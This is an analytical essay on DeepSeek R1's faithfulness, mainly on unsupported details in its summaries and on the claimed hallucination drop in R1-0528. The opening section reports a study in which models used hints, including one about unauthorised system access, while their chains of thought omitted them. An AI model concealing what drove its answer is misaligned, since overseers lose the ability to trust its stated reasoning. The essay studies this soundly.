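A chain of thought is called faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. This differs from the faithfulness of a summary, which depends on a source text. Reasoning can be clear, well organised and in the right language but still leave out what decided the answer.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested this in R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. A hint could be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. The researchers identified the cases where a model had used the hint, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

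R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time on average, and Claude 25%. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, R1 did so only 19% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models were not omitting the hint to save space. Both models were also less faithful on harder questions.

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation was contrived and that the questions were easy enough for a model to answer without much reasoning. It may be harder for a model to hide what it relied on when a problem requires long calculation. The results also depend on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a Claude Sonnet model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had affected the answer. R1's rate ranged from 31.0% to 87.8% across five types of hint, and the five rates averaged 66.6%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other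 Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than ordinary models do, and suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage this.

DeepSeek's corrections did not target unfaithful reasoning. A tidy argument that left out the real reason for a correct answer would have passed the filters and earned the full language reward. Anthropic did not test R1-Zero, so its figures cannot show whether the corrections made R1's reasoning more or less faithful. But they do show that users still have to check R1's answers independently, even when its chain of thought explains them clearly.

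## R1 adds unsupported details to summaries

R1's summaries tend to include details that the original text doesn't contain. The main evidence comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. One of its test passages read, in full, "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." According to Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, R1's summary called Weekly Idol a South Korean television show. That is true, but the passage doesn't mention South Korea, so the summary is unfaithful.

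### Vectara's test

For its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara gives every model the same 1,000 short documents and asks for a concise summary of each, based "solely" on the passage. It sets the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most probable next token. Some models refused some documents because of content filters, so Vectara calculated the results from the 831 that every model summarised.

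*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Vectara and several universities, describes the documents. They came from sources such as BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. Many were fragments, like the one about *Weekly Idol*, that left out context a well-read person or a large language model could easily supply.

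The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) scores each summary against its source, from 0 (completely unsupported) to 1 (completely supported). A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM classes as unsupported, so one added adjective can count as much as an invented event.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells hallucination detection, and its article on R1 ends with an invitation to try its product. It has published the summaries, so outsiders can judge them. But it is unclear whether they can rerun the exact test, because the judge is the commercial version of HHEM according to the leaderboard's documentation, but the free one according to Tamber and colleagues.

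### The result for R1 and other reasoning models

In early 2025, Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. If both rates refer to the 831 documents, HHEM classified about 119 of R1's summaries and 32 of V3's as hallucinated. Vectara also compared three other reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. The summary lengths are from the August 2025 leaderboard.

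| Ordinary model | Rate | Words per summary | Reasoning model | Rate | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.9% | 88 | R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 201 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 | o1 | 2.4% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% | 73 |

The reasoning model had the higher rate in every pair, but the increase was only about seven summaries for OpenAI's o1 and four for Google's Gemini. Length may explain part of the increase for Alibaba's QwQ, which wrote three times as much as its counterpart and so had more chances to add unsupported details. R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, so length can't explain its higher rate.

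The size of R1's increase also depends on the judge. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives results from a second method, developed at Google and called FACTS, in which general-purpose language models judge the summaries:

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
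| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1's hallucination rate was higher than V3's with every judge, about 1.5 times as high with the language models and 3.7 times as high with HHEM. For OpenAI's pair, the order reversed. Vectara concluded at the time that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general hallucinate more.

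Many of R1's rejected summaries probably received very low HHEM scores, although Vectara also suggested that many were borderline, because R1's median score was 0.91, almost the same as V3's 0.93. R1's scores had a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.06 for V3, and a spread that wide requires some very low scores. If 14.3% of R1's summaries scored 0.22 and the rest 0.92, for example, the mean would be 0.82, as Vectara reported, and the standard deviation would be about 0.25.

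HHEM makes many mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested the free version on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Guessing would score 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when judging whole summaries, and the best method, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt, reached 77.4%. They also compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on human labels. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order. The large gap between R1 and V3 is less likely to be a mistake than a one-point gap would be, but neither model's rate is precise.

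### What people found in the summaries

Vectara then had five people check the summaries of 50 articles, chosen at random from those for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. They decided whether each summary contained a hallucination and whether any hallucination was "benign", meaning that general knowledge supports it but the source doesn't.

| Model | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
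|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from benign additions. R1 had only one more summary than V3 with a hallucination that was not benign.

These figures exaggerate how often R1 hallucinates compared with V3, because Vectara included only articles for which HHEM accepted one model's summary and rejected the other's. If HHEM rejected 119 of R1's summaries and 32 of V3's, its verdicts differed on at most 151 of the 831 articles. The sample therefore leaves out at least 680 articles, and HHEM accepted both summaries for most of those. In most of the pairs that remain, HHEM rejected R1's summary and accepted V3's, since it rejected R1's summaries far more often.

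Vectara doesn't give the exact split, but its other figures narrow it down. HHEM's verdicts matched the annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. If those percentages refer to all 50 pairs, HHEM must have rejected R1's summary in 40 to 46 of them and V3's in only four to ten. Such a sample can be used to check HHEM's verdicts, but not to estimate how often each model hallucinates. The annotators overruled at most three of HHEM's rejections of R1, so the fault is real. They also found 12 to 15 unfaithful V3 summaries that HHEM had accepted, which suggests that V3's true hallucination rate is higher than 3.9%.

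Vectara classed 71.7% of R1's hallucinations as benign but acknowledges that its selection may have inflated that share. The distinction between benign and harmful is also uncertain. Tamber and colleagues note that annotators in an earlier project, *FaithBench* (2024), often disagreed about such cases, and Vectara doesn't report how often its own five annotators agreed.

The check helps explain why the language models reported so many fewer hallucinations in R1's summaries. When Vectara asked a language model only whether each summary contained hallucinations, it agreed with the annotators on 14% of R1's summaries and 63% of V3's. A judge that accepted every summary would have agreed on 8% and 62%. Telling the model to analyse each summary sentence by sentence raised its agreement on R1 to 78%. Vectara uses HHEM's 88% agreement to promote its product, but a judge that rejected all of R1's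 summaries in this sample would have agreed on 92%.

Whether a benign addition matters depends on how the summary is used. Few readers would object to R1 describing the 2011 film *Rio* as animated. Another passage reported that police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man, and R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis. The annotators' benign category includes correct guesses, but someone reading only the summary can't tell which details are guesses. A lawyer or doctor who needs to know what a document states would have to check every detail against the original.

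### Giving R1's reasoning to V3

R1 writes a chain of thought before its summary and V3 doesn't, so the chain of thought was an obvious possible cause of the unsupported details. Vectara tested this by inserting R1's reasoning about each article into V3's prompt and telling V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a second test, Vectara added only the instruction "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's usual prompt.

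| Model and prompt | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3 with R1's reasoning | 3.3% |
| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

V3 added unsupported details to slightly fewer summaries when given R1's reasoning, but the difference was only about five summaries and could be chance. If reading R1's reasoning were enough to make a model add details, V3's rate should have risen towards R1's. Vectara concluded that reasoning is probably not the main cause of R1's unsupported details.

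The experiment is good evidence that the text of R1's reasoning doesn't cause the additions, but it doesn't rule out the training that taught R1 to reason. The added details may also have been in R1's reasoning, and V3 may have left them out because its prompt told it to stick to the passage. Vectara doesn't report how often additions such as "South Korean" already appeared in the chain of thought. It also didn't run R1 with an empty chain of thought, which would have shown whether R1 still adds details when it can't reason first.

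One published example does show R1 adding a detail during its reasoning. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models summarise conversations, including one in which a man reports an accident on Circle Drive and says he was trying to get to the Circle Mall. R1's chain of thought placed the accident "near Circle Mall", and its summary repeated this. The paper treats the case as a warning about reasoning, but the human-written reference summary also places the accident near the mall. The phrase the paper highlights as a possible hallucination, about trying to get to the mall, is in the conversation almost word for word.

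Their larger-scale results fit Vectara's experiment better. Language models graded R1's reasoning on 100 conversations and mostly gave it high marks for staying grounded in the dialogue. The grades had little relation to the quality of the summaries that followed.

### A habit of adding helpful detail

Vectara hypothesizes that R1 is "overhelping", or adding information that seems relevant even when told to stick to the source. This fits the high share of benign additions. It also fits a test in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), in which R1 and V3 answered 100 factual questions after reading passages with false information. Both models followed the false passage 78% of the time. R1 sometimes noted the conflict in its chain of thought and then deferred to the user's text. So R1 doesn't seem to disregard its sources more than V3 does when they contradict what it learned in training, but it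 does add more when a source leaves something out.

R1's wording also departs further from its sources. Jin and colleagues measured novelty, the share of a summary's words that don't occur in the source:

novelty = 1 − (words shared with the source / words in the summary)

On transcripts of long meetings, novelty was 0.59 for R1 and 0.45 for V3, and R1's was also higher on the other three collections. New words aren't necessarily errors, since any paraphrase contains them. But *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that answers that copy more from their source tend to contain fewer unsupported statements. Jin and colleagues also had three language models rank summaries of 100 short chats, and the models ranked V3 above R1 for consistency with the dialogue. V3 was one of the judges, so it may have favoured its own style.

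The term "overhelping" describes R1's errors well but doesn't explain what caused them. R1 and V3 share a base model, so the cause must be a difference in their post-training.

### R1's particular training

Two parts of the training DeepSeek describes could plausibly have caused this habit. One is the general examples used to train Dev3, some of which V3 wrote with instructions to consider what users might need beyond their request. The other is the helpfulness reward in the final round, which was based on V3's preferences. The language models in Vectara's check overlooked most of R1's benign additions, so V3 may well have preferred a summary with a useful extra fact, even if the source didn't support it.

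Neither idea has been tested. Guo and colleagues' stage-by-stage tests don't cover the faithfulness of summaries, so they can't show at which stage the additions began. Vectara also hypothesized that R1's specific training might be responsible.

Rates vary widely among the other reasoning models on the leaderboard, which gives this explanation some indirect support. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high had one of the lowest rates, 0.8%, while its o3 had 6.8%. GPT-5 had 1.4% with high reasoning effort and 4.9% with minimal effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same with its thinking mode on (4.5%) as with it off (4.4%). V3-0324, DeepSeek's March update of its non-reasoning model, had 8.0%, twice the rate of the original V3. Long reasoning therefore doesn't have to lead to R1's problem, which can also occur in a milder form in models that don't use a chain of thought.

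*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with OpenAI models on eight collections of texts. The reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 were more faithful to the source than GPT-4.1 was with various prompts that told it to reason. However, giving a reasoning model a larger thinking budget didn't reliably improve its summaries, and sometimes made them less consistent with the source. The comparison with GPT-4.1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models differ in more than how they reason.

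### Reinforcement learning in general

Several research groups argue that outcome-based reinforcement learning itself encourages hallucination. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that R1 hallucinated more often than V3 on three sets of questions, and they found similar increases in QwQ and in models distilled from R1. In 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, they traced most of R1's errors to mistakes in its reasoning.

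They offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and only a correct answer earns a reward. When *p* is small, most attempts teach the model nothing, and a rare success causes a large update. Relative to the square of the average update, the variance is roughly

(1 − *p*) / *p*

This is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in 100 attempts. Li and Ng argue that such erratic training and the need to keep trying varied answers make false statements more likely. They also show that a model which always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change. These arguments explain why a model might fail to learn the right answer, but not why it would add a correct detail to a summary, which is what R1 mostly did.

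A simpler argument concerns guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay *b* for a response nobody checks and *r* for one that passes a check, which the model manages with probability *p*. As a first approximation, GRPO favours attempting the checked response when

*p* × *r* > *b*

Bottman and Oblomkov consider a model that can either answer a mathematics problem or reply "I don't know". In the accuracy reward for R1-Zero and R1, the reward for admitting ignorance, *b*, was 0, so any guess with a chance of being right was the better choice. This could plausibly teach a model to fill gaps. But Bottman and Oblomkov tested small models on logic, code and school mathematics, so their results don't show whether the habit carries over to summaries.

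Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, provide the best evidence that such a habit can spread from one task to another. They asked models for things that require a tool, such as the current time in a village, without providing one, and counted how often the model made one up. Training a small Qwen model with GRPO on school mathematics alone raised the rate. They also trained the model to use tools, either with or without a reasoning step first:

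| Model | Invented a tool when none was available |
|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% |
| Trained to use tools directly | 41.4% |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step accounts for most of the increase. This doesn't contradict Vectara's experiment, because they changed the model's weights by training it to reason, while Vectara only gave V3 a text to read. But the reasoning version also learned the tool task much better, scoring 0.45 against 0.28, so some of the increase may come from a stronger habit of using tools. Inventing a tool is also a much cruder error than adding "South Korean" to a summary.

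R1 did better than V3, however, on tests of factual recall without a source text. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with V3's 23.8%, and was slightly ahead on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Three other models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also improved. Most models trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse, and models trained only on another model's reasoning got worse on average. Yao, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of training stages. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of the full combination as still disputed.

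Li and Ng compared R1 with V3, as did Yao and colleagues, but the two studies asked different questions and reached opposite results. Neither study involved summaries. R1 could recall more facts than V3 and still add facts to a summary that aren't in the source, and better recall might even make benign additions easier.

Some researchers have tried rewarding factual reasoning directly. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) penalises unsupported steps and reports fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao et al., 2025) checks a model's reasoning against Wikipedia. The full method raised a small R1-distilled model's SimpleQA score from 1.92% to 4.56%, but fine-tuning on correct answers alone already brought it to 4.12%. Even if rewarding factual reasoning fixed the problem, that wouldn't prove that outcome-based rewards had caused it.

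Reinforcement learning may have contributed to R1's additions, but the low rates of o1 and o3-mini-high suggest that it doesn't have to cause them this often. Running Vectara's test on R1-Zero would help to separate the explanations, because R1-Zero had the same base model and accuracy reward as R1 but no fine-tuning examples or helpfulness reward. Vectara's leaderboard doesn't include R1-Zero. R1-0528 still reasons at length but had a lower rate of 7.7% on the leaderboard, so a model can reason at length without adding unsupported details as often as R1 did.

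## R1-0528: the claim of fewer hallucinations and the tests of it

DeepSeek called R1-0528 a minor upgrade of R1 but claimed that it hallucinated much less. The company had explained at length how it corrected R1-Zero, but it published neither a method for the claimed reduction in hallucinations nor a test of it.

### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek made the claim in three places, and its strength varied. In its English model card, DeepSeek mentions only "a reduced hallucination rate", without a figure. CSDN's *DeepSeek 更新 DeepSeek-R1-0528,性能强劲直追OpenAI o3*, a Chinese translation of the card, lists this with two other improvements: better support for function calling (which lets the model operate other software) and better support for "vibe coding" (programming by describing the desired result in ordinary language).

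DeepSeek made a stronger claim in the Chinese version of its change log (*更新日志*), writing that the update had very largely suppressed the old R1's hallucination problem. It again gave no figure.

DeepSeek claimed in a WeChat post that R1-0528's hallucination rate was 45% to 50% lower than the old R1's "in scenarios such as rewriting and refinement, summarizing, and reading comprehension". This wording comes from an English translation of the post, Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025). The translation uses "illusion rate" because the Chinese word for hallucination also means illusion. According to GDN Online, the website of a Bahraini newspaper, DeepSeek gave few details when it first released the model and added this longer post later.

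Some accounts of the claim were less exact. GDN Online mentioned rewriting and summarising but not reading comprehension. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rounded the reduction to 50 percent.

In all three tasks, the user supplies a text. A model polishing a job application might add a qualification the applicant never mentioned. In reading comprehension, it might answer a question about a contract with a deadline the contract doesn't contain. DeepSeek's figure therefore concerns unfaithful use of a source, the fault that Vectara had found in R1's summaries. It does not cover factual errors from memory, though a reader could easily assume it does. GDN Online explained hallucinations as "false or misleading output", which describes a wrong date given from memory better than a true but unsupported detail in a summary.

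### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek did not give the hallucination rate for either R1 or R1-0528, so the percentage reduction does not show how often R1-0528 still hallucinates. If R1 hallucinated in 40% of DeepSeek's test cases, a reduction of 47.5% would leave R1-0528 at 21%, or about one case in five. If R1 started at 4%, the new rate would be 2.1%, or about one in 48.

It also didn't identify the test texts, their number or their language, or say who or what judged whether an output was a hallucination. The choice of judge can change the result greatly, as Vectara's tests of the original R1 showed. The range of 45% to 50% is also ambiguous. It could be a margin of error, or the reduction could have been 45% on one task and 50% on another.

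DeepSeek disclosed little about the training. In the model card, it attributes the model's deeper reasoning, but not its lower hallucination rate, to more computing power and unspecified "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" in post-training. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose the fine-tuning data or methods. However, in the WeChat announcement, DeepSeek described the update as optimised against hallucination. This suggests that the company worked on the problem deliberately and that the improvement was not just a side effect of better reasoning. Vectara had published its criticism of R1 months earlier, so DeepSeek had time to respond to it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

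Some companies adopted the model without waiting for independent tests. Global Neighbours reports that Tencent added R1-0528 to ima, its tool for managing personal knowledge, within hours of the release. Unsupported details matter in such a tool because people use it to find out what their own documents contain.

### Longer reasoning as a possible cause

R1-0528 reasons for much longer than R1, at least in mathematics. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the average rose from about 12,000 tokens per question to about 23,000, and accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. DeepSeek warned developers in its change log that complex problems would use more tokens. Users therefore waited longer and paid more for answers to such problems, whether or not the longer reasoning caused the drop in hallucination.

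More reasoning could help with summaries if the model used it to check each detail against the source. DeepSeek published no figures on how long R1-0528 reasons before writing a summary, so it is unclear whether it does more checking there. OpenAI's models offer a rough test of the idea, because users can set how much effort a model puts into reasoning without changing its weights. GPT-5 hallucinated less on Vectara's leaderboard with high effort than with minimal effort. The results for o4-mini, a smaller model, are less clear:

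| Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% |
| o4-mini, default | 4.6% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% |

Some extra reasoning seems to have helped, but the highest setting was no better than the default. The two differ by only about four summaries, which could be chance. Longer reasoning may explain part of R1-0528's improvement, but it doesn't reliably lead to improvement.

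Alternatively, DeepSeek may have changed what it rewarded. If R1's habit of adding details came from its helpfulness reward or its general training examples, penalising unsupported details at either stage could have weakened the habit. But DeepSeek also announced that R1-0528 wrote longer, more complete essays and novels in a style closer to human preferences. Training for such writing encourages a model to add material, so DeepSeek may have had to teach R1-0528 to do so in fiction but not in summaries.

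### Vectara's results for summaries

Vectara tested R1-0528 on the same 1,000 short documents as R1, with the same judge, HHEM. These are the results for the four DeepSeek models released between December 2024 and May 2025. The counts of rejected summaries are estimates, based on the 831 documents that Vectara used to calculate the rates.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Rejected summaries | Words per summary |
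|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.9% | about 32 | 88 |
| R1 | 14.3% | about 119 | 77 |
| V3-0324 | 8.0% | about 66 | 79 |
| R1-0528 | 7.7% | about 64 | 139 |

The hallucination rate fell by 46% from R1 to R1-0528, within the range DeepSeek claimed. Vectara had no obvious commercial reason to confirm DeepSeek's figure.

The table is dated 12 August 2025 but includes V3.1, which DeepSeek released on 21 August, so Vectara must have kept adding results after that date. Vectara documents that it reached the original R1 through DeepSeek's own service, but has no such entry for R1-0528. If it used another company's server, the set-up may have differed. However, a faulty set-up would be more likely to raise the hallucination rate than to lower it, as the gibberish from badly hosted copies of R1 suggests.

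The close match with DeepSeek's range is weaker evidence than it appears, because DeepSeek may have used similar material. Vectara's documents and a free version of its judge are public, so DeepSeek could have measured its improvement on them or trained the model to score well with that judge. There is no evidence that it did either, but readers can't rule it out because DeepSeek keeps its test secret.

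### How precise the 46% is

Vectara gives no margin of error for the change, but the estimated counts are enough for a rough one. The new rate divided by the old one is 64/119, or about 0.54. The usual approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of such a ratio is

√(1/64 + 1/119 − 2/831) ≈ 0.147

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*^(1.96 × 0.147), or about 1.33, gives a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.72. The true fall on documents of this kind therefore lies very roughly between 28% and 60%.

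It is therefore hard to doubt that R1-0528 really improved on this test. But the result can't confirm DeepSeek's figure as precisely as the match suggests, because it is also compatible with a fall of a third.

The calculation treats the two sets of summaries as unrelated, although both models summarised the same documents. Some passages, like the two-sentence one about *Weekly Idol*, probably lead any model to add information. If HHEM rejected both models' summaries for 40 of the documents, for example, the interval would narrow to between 32% and 57%. Vectara's table doesn't show how many documents had both summaries rejected.

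The interval covers only chance in the choice of documents, and HHEM also makes mistakes. Let *t* be a model's true hallucination rate, *s* the share of unfaithful summaries that HHEM catches and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly rejects. The rate in the table is then

observed rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*

If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the true fall works out as

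(14.3 − 7.7) / (14.3 − *f*)

with *f* in percentage points. The share of unfaithful summaries that HHEM catches drops out of the formula. With no wrongful rejections, the fall is 46%. If HHEM wrongly rejects 3% of faithful summaries, the true fall is 58%, because those rejections stay about the same for both models and hide part of the improvement.

That reasoning fails if HHEM's error rates differ between the two models. R1-0528's summaries are much longer, and a small unsupported detail may be harder to detect among 139 words than among 77. Suppose that HHEM detects 80% of R1's unfaithful summaries but only 60% of R1-0528's, and never rejects a faithful one. The true rates would then be 17.9% for R1 and 12.8% for R1-0528, a fall of only 28%. To test this, people would have to check random samples of both models' summaries, regardless of how HHEM classified them.

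302.AI, a company that resells access to AI models, compared the two versions in *新版 DeepSeek-R1-0528 对比旧版区别在哪?* (2025) and found no clear difference in hallucination. Its comparison was too small to set against Vectara's result. At R1's rate of 14.3%, a test of ten summaries would have none rejected about 21% of the time, so even the old model could easily look faultless.

### What the longer summaries mean

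HHEM rejected 7.7% of R1-0528's summaries, down from 14.3% for R1, even though R1-0528's were 80% longer, at 139 words. Longer summaries give a model more chances to add something that isn't in the source, so the improvement is larger than the difference between the two rates. If R1 had written 139-word summaries with the same risk per word, HHEM would have rejected about 24% of them, more than three times R1-0528's rate.

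But the risk per word probably doesn't stay constant as a summary gets longer. The test's median document has about 217 words. A 139-word summary of it can keep most of the content and wording, while a 77-word summary has to condense and rephrase more. Long and colleagues found that copying tends to go with fewer unsupported statements, so writing longer summaries may have made it easier for R1-0528 to be faithful. Vectara doesn't report how much of the wording either model copied.

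Other models on the leaderboard show that length alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 119 words and had a rate of 3.3%. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 averaged 141 words, about as many as R1-0528, and had a rate of 11.7%.

Vectara's prompt asks for a "concise summary", and R1-0528 followed that instruction less well than R1. Only two models in the table, WizardLM-2 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote more words than R1-0528. A test that counts only unsupported statements doesn't penalise length, and a model could in theory get a perfect score by repeating the whole document.

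Vectara's annotators had classed about 72% of the original R1's hallucinations as benign. Vectara hasn't published a similar check of R1-0528, so it is also unclear which kind of hallucination became rarer. If the 72% share held for all of the original R1's roughly 119 rejected summaries, about 85 contained benign additions and 34 contained other errors. R1-0528 had about 55 fewer rejected summaries. If the reduction was entirely in benign cases, the 34 more serious ones would remain and make up over half of the new total. If both kinds fell by the same proportion, only about 18 serious ones would remain. The difference matters to users who worry more about wrong information than about extra information.

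### Still more hallucinations than V3

R1-0528 closed about 63% of the gap in hallucination rate between R1 and V3. Its rate was still twice V3's, and a difference of 32 summaries out of 831 is unlikely to be due to chance. So the claim in DeepSeek's Chinese change log that the update very largely suppressed the problem is too strong for summaries. The claim of a 45% to 50% reduction fits the evidence better.

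R1-0528 did about as well as V3-0324. Its hallucination rate was 0.3 points lower, a difference of two or three summaries. By the end of May, DeepSeek's reasoning model no longer added more unsupported details than its current conversation model, but partly because the conversation model had become worse.

An entry in the Chinese change log may help to explain that decline. DeepSeek wrote that it had improved V3-0324's Chinese writing, aligned its style with R1's, and made its answers fuller and more detailed when asked to analyse reports in Chinese searches. If R1's habit of adding details was part of its style, V3-0324 could have picked it up from this training. Vectara's documents are in English, so the habit would have had to carry over from Chinese to English. DeepSeek doesn't describe how it matched the styles, and other changes in the March update could also have raised the rate. But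 the timing fits the idea that the additions came from how DeepSeek trained R1 to write rather than from long reasoning, since V3-0324 answers without a separate chain of thought.

These rates can vary widely among models built on the same base. The German software consultancy TNG made DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera by combining the weights of R1, R1-0528 and V3-0324. HHEM rejected 5.5% of its summaries, fewer than for any of those three models, though the gap between 5.5% and 7.7% is about 18 summaries and could be chance. The merged model's summaries averaged 79 words, about the same as R1's, but HHEM rejected far fewer of them, so a lower rate evidently didn't require summaries as long as R1-0528's.

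### Rewriting and reading comprehension

Vectara's result supports DeepSeek's claim, but the test covers only one of the three tasks, summarising, and only short texts in English. DeepSeek made the claim to Chinese users, who would mostly summarise Chinese texts, and the test doesn't measure how well the model does that.

FRAMES, one of the tests in DeepSeek's score table, which CSDN reproduces, gives some indirect evidence about reading comprehension. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. R1 scored 82.5 and R1-0528 scored 83.0, so the share of wrong answers fell from 17.5% to 17.0%, a relative drop of about 3%. If hallucination had caused most of R1's mistakes and DeepSeek had halved it, the score would have risen to about 90. This result doesn't refute the claim, since a model can also fail these questions by overlooking an article or combining the right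 facts wrongly, but it doesn't support a large improvement in reading comprehension either.

Lech Mazur's LLM Confabulation Leaderboard, which *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* cites as outside evidence, tests for hallucination more directly by asking questions that the supplied text doesn't answer. Any answer to one of these questions counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard also records how often a model fails to answer questions that the text does answer, because otherwise a model that always refused would come first.

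The original R1 did better than V3 on Mazur's test but worse on Vectara's leaderboard. OpenAI's o1 invented fewer answers than R1, but R1 more often answered the questions that had an answer. Mazur thinks tests like Vectara's can be very misleading, because the model that judges the summaries makes many mistakes and produces a different ranking.

The criticism of the judge has some merit, because the free HHEM had poor accuracy in Tamber and colleagues' tests. But Vectara's annotators confirmed nearly all of HHEM's rejections of R1, so a bad judge can't explain why R1 did worse than V3 on Vectara's test. The two tests probably measure different behaviors, so R1 could do well on Mazur's and badly on Vectara's. Mazur's measures whether the model notices that an answer is missing, while Vectara's measures whether it adds missing information without being asked.

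Mazur's test bears on DeepSeek's claim because it is close to reading comprehension. R1 already did better than V3 on this test, so R1-0528 may have had less to correct here than in summarising. The comparison covers only the January version of R1. Testing R1-0528 in the same way would show whether its rate of invented answers also fell by about half, and whether it left more answerable questions unanswered as a result.

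Tamber and colleagues developed another method, FaithJudge, that could check Vectara's result without HHEM. It uses articles for which people have already marked the hallucinations in several models' summaries. A language model receives those marked examples along with a new summary of the same article, and judges the new one. If annotators have marked "South Korean" as unsupported in one summary of the *Weekly Idol* passage, the judge is more likely to flag it in another. This could address the main weakness of ordinary language-model judges, which missed most of R1's benign additions. FaithJudge also covers answers to questions about a supplied text, so it could test a second part of DeepSeek's claim. Tamber and colleagues first published it in May 2025, shortly before R1-0528 came out, so their original results don't include the new model.

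Rewriting is the hardest of the three tasks to test. A summary should contain only what its source supports, but someone who asks for a livelier version of a paragraph may welcome a new image or example. A judge would have to separate changes of style from changes of fact, and DeepSeek hasn't explained how it did this. Neither Vectara nor Mazur tests rewriting, so the only evidence for DeepSeek's figure is the company's own report.

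Vectara has since introduced a more detailed leaderboard. Its scores come from a new test, so they can't simply be combined with the older ones to extend the comparison between R1 and R1-0528.

### Factual errors from memory

DeepSeek doesn't claim in its announcement that R1-0528 makes fewer mistakes than R1 when recalling facts, and its results give no reason to assume so. On SimpleQA, the share of correct answers fell from 30.1% for R1 to 27.8% for R1-0528. That is about 100 fewer correct answers on the benchmark's 4,326 questions, which is probably not just chance. In the same table, R1-0528 improved on R1 from 71.5 to 81.0 on graduate-level science questions and from 8.5 to 17.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Longer reasoning helps a model work out an answer, but it can't supply a fact that the base model never learned, and both versions have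 the same base model.

The lower score doesn't mean that R1-0528 hallucinates more from memory. SimpleQA sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and DeepSeek published only the share of correct ones. The remaining 72.2% could be any mixture of wrong answers and refusals. In the following table, the shares of correct answers are real and the refusals are invented:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of attempts |
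|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30.1% | 10% | 59.9% | 67% |
| R1-0528, if it seldom refuses | 27.8% | 2% | 70.2% | 72% |
| R1-0528, if it often refuses | 27.8% | 40% | 32.2% | 54% |

R1-0528 gets fewer questions right than R1, but DeepSeek's published score doesn't show how often it refused to answer. R1-0528 would make more false statements than R1 if it refused rarely, and about half as many if it refused often.

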